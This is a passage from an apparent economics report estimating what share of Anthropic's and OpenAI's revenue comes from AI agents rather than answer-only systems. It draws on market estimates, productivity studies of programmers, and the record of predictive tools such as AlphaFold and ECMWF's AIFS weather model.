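Run rates add a further complication because they project a year's revenue from about a month of sales. According to a definition from the commentary service Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of consumption-based sales by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. The result matched later sales fairly well in this case. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July, and its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion.

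| US$ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | 0.386 | 4.59 | 33.24 (January–September) |
| Anthropic, consumption-based part | – | about 3.8 | 13.0–13.5 (January–June) |
| Claude Code, run rate | – | nearly 1 (October) | 2.5 (February) |
| OpenAI, revenue | 3.7 | about 13 | 6.7 (April–June) |
| OpenAI, run rate | about 6 | about 20 (year end) | almost 50 (September) |

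### Menlo's estimate of business spending

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates how much businesses spend on using AI, without starting from the sellers' accounts. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the models. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits when people believe demand is strong. It puts the spending at $8.5 billion in 2024, $33 billion in 2025 and $177 billion "by September 2026". Applications make up $77.3 billion of the 2026 figure, including $34.0 billion for coding and $25.0 billion for chatbots.

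The $177 billion is almost certainly an annual rate, because businesses can't have spent that much in nine months. Menlo attributes 69% of it, or $122 billion, to the AI laboratories. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33 billion. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and at most $12.5 billion in the third, assuming July and August were as good as September. If its first quarter was no better than its second, its nine-month total was under $26 billion, and the two companies together took in less than $60 billion, including everything that consumers paid.

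Annualised figures fit Menlo's estimate much better. Anthropic's third quarter comes to $68 billion a year. For OpenAI, the figure near $70 billion is the suitable one because Menlo is estimating what customers pay, including through cloud companies. If the share of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT's consumers has stayed the same since 2025, they would account for about $29 billion. That leaves about $109 billion from businesses across the two companies. Google and the smaller laboratories would have to supply the remaining $13 billion, which is believable.

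Menlo's total is therefore plausible as an annual rate, and Menlo describes the increase as "new annual spending". But businesses will have spent much less than that over the past year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, according to the newsletter thezvi, which is only half its annualised third-quarter revenue. If Menlo's $33 billion for 2025 is what businesses spent that year, part of the fivefold growth it reports comes from comparing a year's spending with an annual rate.

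For agents, Menlo's most useful estimate is that sales of the laboratories' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Companies' statements support the starting figure, since Claude Code alone reached a run rate of $1 billion in late 2025. The $24 billion is harder to confirm and depends on Menlo's judgement. If Claude Code had kept its 13% share of Anthropic's revenue, it would have been earning about $9 billion a year by the third quarter, and the other $15 billion would have to come from Codex and smaller competitors. Alternatively, Claude Code may have grown faster than the rest of Anthropic's business, as Grandhi's remark that it is driving spending suggests.

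The $25.0 billion for chatbots covers both answers and actions, since many chatbots can now search a company's files, fill in a spreadsheet or send a message. Some customers pay for these abilities and others only ask questions, but both are billed the same way, so the figure doesn't show how much businesses pay for answers alone. Menlo groups chatbots with coding as areas where agents work well because they can act and check the results. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing agents for businesses, so the overlap between chatbots and agents will probably grow.

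The coding total has a similar problem. It includes $10 billion for tools from companies other than the laboratories. Some of these tools carry out whole tasks, but others only suggest the next few lines for a programmer to accept.

### Predictive software is still the largest segment

Language models are only part of the market for AI software. Companies have long bought programs that score, classify and forecast, for example to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent or how many coats a shop will sell. The research firm Omdia (2026) calls this predictive AI and counts it separately from generative AI, which produces text, code and images, and from agentic AI. Its forecast, published in November 2026, covers about 120 uses in 20 industries and eight regions.

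Omdia expects AI software revenue to exceed $200 billion in 2026, double the 2024 level. It expects generative AI revenue to grow by 139% that year, and agentic AI revenue to grow even faster from a smaller base. The forecast reflects Omdia's largest upward revision since the COVID-19 pandemic. Omdia expects growth to slow afterwards but average 30% a year from 2025 to 2031, with agentic AI averaging 104%. It expects generative AI to overtake predictive AI as the largest segment in 2028.

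Predictive AI is the largest of the three segments, so it must have at least a third of the total, which is roughly $67 billion in 2026. That is more than Anthropic and OpenAI earned together in the first nine months of the year.

Agentic AI must have been a very small part of the market in 2025. Growth of 104% a year for six years multiplies a segment by 2.04⁶, or about 72, while growth of 30% a year multiplies the whole market by 1.3⁶, or about 4.8. Agentic AI can't be larger than the whole market in 2031, so its share in 2025 was at most 4.8/72, or just under 7%. The whole market was less than $200 billion, so agentic AI was at most about $13 billion.

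Omdia's agentic segment also seems to leave out products that most people would include. Omdia lists coding tools and AI assistants among the drivers of generative AI, so it probably counts at least some of the spending that Menlo assigns to coding agents as generative. Omdia counts only the AI component of a product. If a bank pays $100,000 for accounting software with a forecasting feature, the total includes only the feature's share of the price. Neil Dunay, who runs the forecast, thinks that the distinction between generative and agentic AI may lose its meaning as assistants take on more tasks, and that the market may come to sort products by how autonomous they are.

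The size of the predictive segment shows that companies will pay a lot for predictions. It is weaker evidence that people will act on predictions themselves, because the buyer's software often acts on them instead. When a bank's model gives a card payment a 97% chance of being fraudulent, another program blocks the card within a second, and nobody at the bank looks at the number. These predictors are also narrow and come from many sellers, so their sales don't show how much one general predictor could earn.

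Few well-known AI companies now sell only answers. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions from published research, comes close. It is free for doctors and makes its money from advertising. Its revenue therefore depends on what drug companies will pay to reach doctors, and could be far below what the answers are worth to doctors or their patients. AI search is moving away from pure answers. Perplexity, which became known for answering questions with a short text and links, released a browser in 2025 that can carry out tasks on websites.

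Menlo puts healthcare applications, excluding the AI labs' own, at $3.7 billion a year, or only 5% of the application market. That figure includes software that writes up medical notes and handles billing, so medical answering services must be a small part of what businesses spend on AI applications. However, the figure may leave out advertising income.

### Lower and upper bounds

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts, together with Menlo's estimate for coding agents, give rough limits for the share of revenue that comes from actions.

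The lower bound counts only revenue from the laboratories' own coding agents as actions and treats everything else as answers. This is too strict, since it counts all of Cursor's payments as answers. The bound for 2024 is roughly zero because Claude Code was not yet on sale. For 2025, figures are available only for Claude Code. Its run rates imply about $17 million a month in June and July, $42 million in August and September, and $83 million from October to December, which adds up to roughly $0.4 billion. For September 2026, the bound is Menlo's figure of $24 billion.

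The upper bound counts all revenue as coming from actions, except consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT. It uses the lowest estimate of their share, 55%, for both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, it assumes that consumers pay no more than they did at the end of 2025, when they paid 55% of a $20 billion run rate, or $11 billion a year. The bound is high because it counts every business chatbot and every summary as an action.

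| | 2024, revenue | 2025, revenue | September 2026, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | $4.1 billion | $17.6 billion | $118 billion |
| The laboratories' own coding agents | about 0 | about $0.4 billion | $24 billion |
| Lower bound for actions | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT | $2.0 billion | $7.2 billion | at least $11 billion |
| Upper bound for actions | 50% | 59% | 91% |

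Either bound could be wrong. Some consumers pay for ChatGPT mainly because it includes Codex, and excluding them would make the upper bound even higher. The lower bound is slightly too high because Menlo's $24 billion includes revenue from a few agents that belong to Google or other companies. It would fall to 17% if OpenAI's revenue, counted by Anthropic's method, were closer to $70 billion.

The two bounds for 2026 are about $83 billion a year apart, and most of that gap is model use that developers and businesses pay for by the token. If half of the gap comes from agents, they account for 56% of total revenue. Agents' actual share of the gap may be larger, because they generate most of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter's customers are developers, who use agents more than most people do. It is reasonable to guess that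 more than half of the two companies' revenue already comes from agents, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

Revenue from answers has also grown, though its share has probably fallen. Consumers paid about $2 billion for ChatGPT in 2024 and $7 billion in 2025. Agents' share has so far grown mostly because of new spending, not because people stopped paying for answers.

For a company that sold only answers, the amount of revenue from answers matters more than the share. On these bounds, answers earn Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $11 billion to $94 billion a year. Grandhi reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only $2.4 billion of it on serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion, or $13 billion a year, went mostly on developing and testing models. The two companies' combined revenue from answers would not cover Anthropic's $13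 billion if it is near the bottom of the range, but would cover it about seven times over if it is near the top.

A newcomer also couldn't train one good model and rely on its sales for long. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so customers evidently switch quickly to the newest models. A Scientist AI that matched the best commercial systems at release would have to match their successors within months.

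## Do companies that buy agents get the value that was forecast?

So far, people have tended to underestimate how much companies would spend on AI and overestimate how quickly it would change those companies. Programmers use agents more heavily than most other workers, and the larger studies of programmers find gains in output, though much smaller than the growth in spending. An answer-only system would have to compete with agents for that spending.

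### How analysts forecast the market

Research firms usually forecast a market by estimating current sales and applying an assumed growth rate. Suppose a firm estimates that companies spend $5 billion a year on agents. If spending grows 45% a year, the market will be worth 5 × 1.45⁶, or about $46 billion, after six years. At 35% a year, it will be worth about $30 billion. If the firm also counted drafting assistants, like the one that prepares the invoice reminder for approval, it might start from $8 billion and, at 45% growth, forecast $74 billion. All three forecasts cover the same buyers and differ only in what the analyst calls an agent and how fast the analyst expects sales to grow. Omdia's forecast of 104% annual growth for agentic AI depends on the same two judgements.

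Some forecasts are not about money. The advisory firm Gartner predicted in May 2026 that by 2027 over 65% of engineering teams using agentic coding would treat the code editor as optional, according to IT-Online. That might well come true, but it covers only teams that already use agents, and a team could stop opening its code editor without producing more.

Sellers' own projections are easier to check. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) relays a report that Anthropic hoped to raise its revenue from about $4.7 billion in 2025 to $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and $70 billion in 2028. The 2025 figure was Anthropic's most optimistic projection for that year, and it was nearly right, since revenue came to $4.59 billion. The 2026 projection was far too low, since Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September alone. If the fourth quarter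 only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, roughly eleven times the 2025 total and well above the projection for 2027.

GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store and share code, made a similar mistake. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026) reports that its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said in the spring of 2026 that users were making 275 million commits (saved sets of changes to a program) a week. At that pace, the year's total would be about 14 billion. But Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) gives 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September, a total of 10.3 billion in two months.

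Buyers also underestimated how much AI they would use. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis, 2026). If the budget was meant to last all year, Uber was spending three times as fast as it had planned.

AI has reduced companies' workforces less often than managers and employees predicted. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey on AI, 32% of respondents in 2025 whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that only 14% of respondents to the next survey reported that it had. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

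| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | $15.2 billion | $33.24 billion in nine months |
| Commits on GitHub in 2026 | about 14 billion | 10.3 billion in August and September alone |
| Uber's AI spending in 2026 | one year's budget | budget gone in four months |
| Respondents whose organisation cut its workforce because of AI | 32% | 14% |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the first two attracted attention partly because their numbers were so extreme. A company that keeps its staff may also be gaining by producing more with them. Still, spending might grow faster than its effects, because a manager can give a thousand employees access to an agent in an afternoon, but changing their daily work takes much longer.

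### What companies report about their profits

The McKinsey survey ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and 1,719 people in 97 countries answered it. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their employer was "scaling" agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit). The figure was 39% the year before, according to IT Brief Australia, and Tinkoff and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same.

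A yes-or-no question can miss a lot of change. A company where AI's share of profit rose from 1% last year to 4% now would answer "yes" both times. But McKinsey also counted respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its value as significant. They made up about 6% of the sample in both years, so large gains don't seem to have spread either.

The survey's 37% figure covers profits from AI that answers questions as well as from agents, so the effect of agents alone can't be isolated. Chatbots are still the most widely used tool, with 47% of respondents saying their organisation was scaling them, compared with about 20% for coding agents and a similar share for other agents. The most successful 6% were twice as likely as the others to be scaling coding agents and 2.7 times as likely to be scaling other agents, but they were also more likely to be scaling chatbots (77%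 compared with 45%). Nearly three quarters of them had redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. The sample included only 92 of them, and a company with healthy profits may simply have more money to spend on agents.

One result does point to a gain from coding agents. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with these tools. These organisations saved the purchase price, but they must now maintain the software themselves.

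Individual respondents were much more positive about AI than the profit figure would suggest. Eighty percent said that AI had made them more productive, and half said that it helped them make better decisions, a benefit that an answer-only system could provide. This gap has at least two possible explanations. Companies may be failing to turn individual gains into profit, which is the view of McKinsey, a firm that sells advice on that problem. Individuals may also be overestimating their gains.

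### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the second explanation in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Willison reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

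METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. The ten who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI. The 47 newcomers were about 4% faster, a speedup small enough to be due to chance. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis, estimated an average speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted that AI would save substantial time, so they had some idea of where it would help.

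METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable. Many more programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do even some of their tasks without AI. If those who gain the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the experiment underestimates the gain. METR thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

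Some programmers refused METR's $50 an hour because they didn't want to work without AI, so they clearly value it. They may value it because it saves time, which would profit their employer, or because it takes over the tedious parts of the job, which might benefit the employer little. In another METR survey, reported by VibecodedThis, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. That estimate needs some independent support, because people in the first trial misjudged even their own speed.

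### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared program.

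The researchers had records of 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had reached its goal by the tenth month. The average active programmer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. But other things changed at the company during that time, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among programmers whose use of AI had not changed.

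Suppose one programmer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues who don't adopt it go from 20 to 24. The adopter's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase. The method works only if, without AI, the adopters' output would have grown by the same factor as their colleagues'.

On this basis, output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the effect is 42% in the simplest model, but 14% and 18% in two models that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. Neither of the lower estimates is statistically significant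 at the 5% level. Those two models may underestimate the effect, because they attribute much of the rapid growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

Programmers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests their employer counted, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of work, which could mean that programmers finally had time for old faults or that AI was introducing new ones. The company's records don't reveal which, and He and colleagues say their checks do not show what the extra code was worth.

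Some of the burden fell on the people who check the code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about sudden failures but is little evidence about faults that take a year to appear.

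The company's spending grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly Claude Code spending per programmer rose from $42 to $856, about twentyfold, while pull requests per programmer rose by a factor of 1.7. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose from under $2 to about $19.

Still, $856 is small compared with a programmer's salary. If a programmer costs the company $15,000 a month (an assumed figure), the agent adds less than 6%, and a 6% rise in useful output would pay for it. If the main estimate of 46% more pull requests is right, and each extra one is worth only a fifth of an ordinary one, useful output would rise by about 9%. The company could therefore be gaining comfortably even though each additional dollar buys less than the one before. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' time, and the result would be very different if spending rose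 another twentyfold.

The company was also unusually well suited to agents, because it put no limit on spending and much of its code was recent. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022. The estimate for older codebases was 12%, which could have been due to chance. Many large companies run mostly on old code, so they can probably expect smaller gains.

### Why ten times more code does not mean ten times more software

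*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the extra code further, to the point where somebody might use it. The study combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of when more than 100,000 programmers adopted AI tools. It matched each adopter with a programmer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

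The tools came in three generations. The first suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed, and commits rose by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. This is good evidence that buyers get more value when tools can act as well as suggest, at least if commits are what they want.

The gains shrink at each stage from writing code to releasing it. With all three generations in use, programmers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions packaged for users).

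Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How much the final output grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. They estimate 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that implies. If A is the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1, output is

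Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles A and people put in the same effort as before, Y is 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If AI makes code unlimited, the first term vanishes and Y is 1.26. Nearly all the available gain comes from the first doubling. Companies can get more only by raising H or by having AI take over part of the human work, such as testing and review. That gives them a reason to buy more autonomous agents even when the agents they already have produce more code than they can use.

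Users have not yet benefited much from the additional software. The researchers counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose overall, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any store, and a growing share had almost no users. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study also excludes software that companies write for internal use, where an agent could save money without outsiders noticing.

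Both studies end before the largest increase in agents' activity. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) gives the main results of GitHub's 2026 Octoverse report, which covers the twelve months to September 30. Agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40%, or 110 million, in September. Programmers merged 1.3 billion pull requests over the year, or about 108 million a month, compared with 43.2 million a month in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025).

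Pull requests that involved an agent also became more likely to be merged. In February, 83% of them were merged within two weeks, compared with 86% of other pull requests. By September, the rate was 90% for those involving an agent and still 86% for the rest. The increase could reflect better code or reviewers who no longer read what they approve, as happened to some extent at the company that He and colleagues studied. GitHub sells its own coding agent and has no obvious way to see what the merged code is worth to anybody.

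More code creates costs. GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year to keep up, according to Tom's Hardware. Its customers mostly pay a fixed subscription per person, so GitHub may not recover the cost of this extra traffic, as DonanımHaber points out.

### Would customers spend more if they gained nothing?

Customer spending is evidence that agents are valuable, because customers who gained nothing would stop paying. Anthropic's customers have increased their spending. The company reports in its prospectus a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that for every $100 customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left or cut back (The Indian Express, 2026). In June, PitchBook had estimated the rate at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

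An average of this kind can hide large differences between customers. Suppose ten companies each spent $100 last year. This year five have left, four still spend $100 and one spends $8,600. Total spending rose from $1,000 to $9,000, so the retention rate is 900%, although half the customers left and only one is spending more.

Anthropic's five largest accounts supplied 36% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. Revenue from all other customers rose from about $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion over the same period, although some of it came from new customers, whom the retention rate excludes. The number of customers who spend at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. According to Sacra, they paid $26.1 billion over twelve months, an average of $2.2 million each. A company that spends that much usually has someone responsible for checking what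 it gets for the money. Many of these customers also pay by use, so they can cut back without waiting for a contract to end.

The reply is therefore a strong argument against the claim that agents are worthless, since thousands of companies with money at stake evidently expect to gain from them. But a company renews when it expects the value to exceed the price, and that expectation can be wrong. The customers in the invoice example paid more for their agent than it saved them in staff time, and they would probably have kept renewing until somebody checked the records.

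Customers who are wrong about an agent's value will find out sooner if they measure it. The programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, even though they had just finished the tasks themselves. In McKinsey's survey, the most successful organisations were twice as likely as the others to have a defined process for measuring what AI does for them, so many buyers presumably have none.

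A company may also spend more because it is investing in skills that it expects to bring gains later. He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work around them. A buyer who reasons this way can be right to spend more than the agent earns today, and its spending will reflect a forecast of later gains.

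Employees may also use agents to impress their managers. DonanımHaber describes "tokenmaxxing", in which internal rankings encourage engineers to compete to use the most AI. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon shut down such a ranking after employees gamed it. Tokens used to climb a ranking count towards Anthropic's retention rate in the same way as useful ones.

Even where the gains are real, spending isn't proportional to their size. The software company that set out to double its output would have had a retention rate of about 2,000% per programmer over nine months, while pull requests rose by 70%. To learn how much buyers gain, a company could randomly assign some teams a large budget for agents and others a small one, then compare their costs and finished products after a year. Retention would also be better evidence if it stayed high after several rounds of budget cuts.

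### Companies that cut back

One in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation was restricting its use of AI because of operating costs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) says some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of its running costs, but does not name any.

Programmers at the software company in the study by He and colleagues were using Cursor, an agent tool, by February 2025. The company discontinued its use a year later, when most of them had already moved to Claude Code and spending on agents was rising steeply. Anthropic may have lost nothing from the switch, since Cursor also runs on its models. Amazon dropped the ranking but kept the agents. Neither company gave up on agents altogether. Other buyers probably have without reporting it, since companies seldom publicize their failures.

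Cost limits are also ambiguous evidence about value. The organisations that profit most from AI were about three times as likely as the others to say that cost was holding back their use of coding agents. They seem to want more agent work than they can afford at current prices, since a buyer disappointed with a product would be unlikely to complain about the cost of using more of it. Of all respondents, 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

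About one respondent in ten reported cost limits on chatbots, and about the same number reported them on coding agents and on other agents. More than twice as many organisations are scaling chatbots as agents, so cost limits are more common for agents relative to their use. A cheap system that only answers questions could do some of the work that buyers can't afford to give to an agent, if they have people free to act on the answers.

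## What have pure predictors delivered in biology, weather forecasting and medical imaging?

Biologists, weather forecasters and radiologists have used AI that only answers questions for long enough to see results. These systems are narrow predictors. They estimate the shape of a protein, next week's weather or the risk that an X-ray shows cancer, and people decide what to do about it. They have made forecasts more accurate, helped radiologists find more cancers and changed which proteins biologists study. People get much of this benefit free, so it doesn't appear in any company's revenue, and its value is harder to show.

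### AlphaFold and its free database

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) put the cost of one structure at around $100,000 or more. Researchers have determined about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

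AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, but DeepMind trained it on protein sequences and known structures instead of ordinary text (Fortune, 2025). The model also compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms. For example, if the 12th and 80th amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often persists only if the other changes too. So if the two change together across many species, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

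The output is a three-dimensional structure with a confidence score (pLDDT) from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score estimates how accurately the model has placed that part of the chain, so a biologist can tell which regions of a prediction to rely on. It serves a similar purpose to a probability, though it is not one. Several studies that Hill and Stein cite found that the score closely tracks accuracy on structures the model had not trained on.

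AlphaFold's accuracy is unusually well established because biologists had been running a blind test, a contest called CASP, since 1994. Every two years, the organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and contestants predict them from the amino acid sequences. Each prediction's score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their correct positions, and the organisers treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016, the winning teams' averages rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged almost 90 in 2020.

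DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted protein structures for free in July 2021, rather than selling the predictions. A year later it expanded the free database to more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one known to science.

### What biologists did with the predictions

The number of new experimental structures hardly changed up to early 2024, according to Hill and Stein, even though so many predicted structures were available for free. They suggest that this may be inefficient, since scientists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

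Many laboratories now use AlphaFold's predictions to make their experiments easier. X-ray measurements of a protein crystal capture only part of the information researchers need, and they usually fill the gap by starting from the structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative, they used to have no such starting structure. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that the share of these proteins for which researchers used a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release. By the end of the study period, more than half of the structures determined for these proteins relied on AlphaFold for the starting structure.

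AlphaFold also affected research that uses protein structures without determining them. Hill and Stein followed about 570,000 biologically important proteins, of which only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Those 8% gained little information from the predictions, so they serve as a comparison group. The number of papers about the other 92% rose by 16% to 25% relative to the comparison group, and by more than 35% by 2024. Some of this relative increase could be attention that moved from one group to the other, so total research may have grown less than the percentages suggest.

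The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, was essential for fertilisation, but she didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for another protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that three sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer, and the team's experiments supported the idea. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for Scientist AI, except that here the people had to think of the theory themselves.

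Drug research has not visibly changed in the same way. Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of whether possible drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins. They could have missed an increase, because their data are noisy and omit most of what drug companies do in private. Biologists may also need years to learn which of these proteins matter in disease before anyone tries to develop a drug.

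Other studies disagree about AlphaFold's effect on experimental work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, which tended to be more unusual, but published only 2.5% more papers. They warn that productive researchers may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, which would help explain how adopters could submit so many more structures while total submissions barely changed. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, where both authors work, kept control of the methods and the report.

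Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about unusual proteins. They compared proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it doesn't. Confident predictions raised the number of experimental structures by 41%, but nearly all of the increase came from further work on already-solved proteins. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and the first structures that laboratories produced were more similar to known ones.

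The 41% is also a relative change, so the total could have stayed flat if laboratories moved their effort from one kind of protein to another. The disagreement over novelty is harder to resolve. Mohnen and Gans follow about 530,000 proteins rather than the researchers who chose to use AlphaFold, and they account for how much scientists already knew about each protein. Their result is therefore probably the better guide to where experiments are going. If they are right, AlphaFold is shifting laboratories' work away from the unfamiliar proteins whose structures would be most useful for training a future predictor.

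AlphaFold's users pay nothing. DeepMind paid to develop it, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a publicly funded institute, hosts the database. Google's parent company, Alphabet, hopes to make money through Isomorphic Labs, which it set up in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold and its successors. In January 2024, Isomorphic announced partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought it $82.5 million upfront, about as much as Claude Code earned each month at the end of 2025. Isomorphic could receive up to $2.9 billion more if the work reaches agreed milestones, so most of the money depends on what happens after the prediction. Its partners are also paying for help designing drugs, a much larger service than supplying protein structures.

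### Weather forecasts learned from past weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund, supplies national weather services with forecasts for up to 15 days ahead, as well as longer-range ones. Its traditional model, which needs a supercomputer, divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move.

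A machine-learning model learns the same task from records, mainly ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of several decades of weather from past observations and a physics model. In training, the model is given the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with ERA5's state for that time, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole archive. To make a forecast, the model starts from today's atmosphere, predicts its state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the next starting point, reaching 15 days after 60 steps.

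Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, produced a single forecast for each period. It was one of several models that began to rival or outperform physics-based forecasting, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). DeepMind's GenCast, from 2024, produced many possible forecasts for the same period, which lets users estimate probabilities. ECMWF built its own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) and began running it daily in February 2025, alongside its physics model.

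In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts each time it runs. If 17 of the 51 show frost at an airport on Thursday night, the chance of frost is about 33%, provided the system is well calibrated. ECMWF (2025) considers this much more valuable to users than a single forecast, however accurate.

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, and ECMWF publishes its scores. Its AI model, AIFS, makes errors 5% to 15% smaller than its physics model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Rain forecasts have improved by up to a day, so a four-day forecast can be as good as a three-day forecast used to be. AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but it tends to underestimate how strong they will be.

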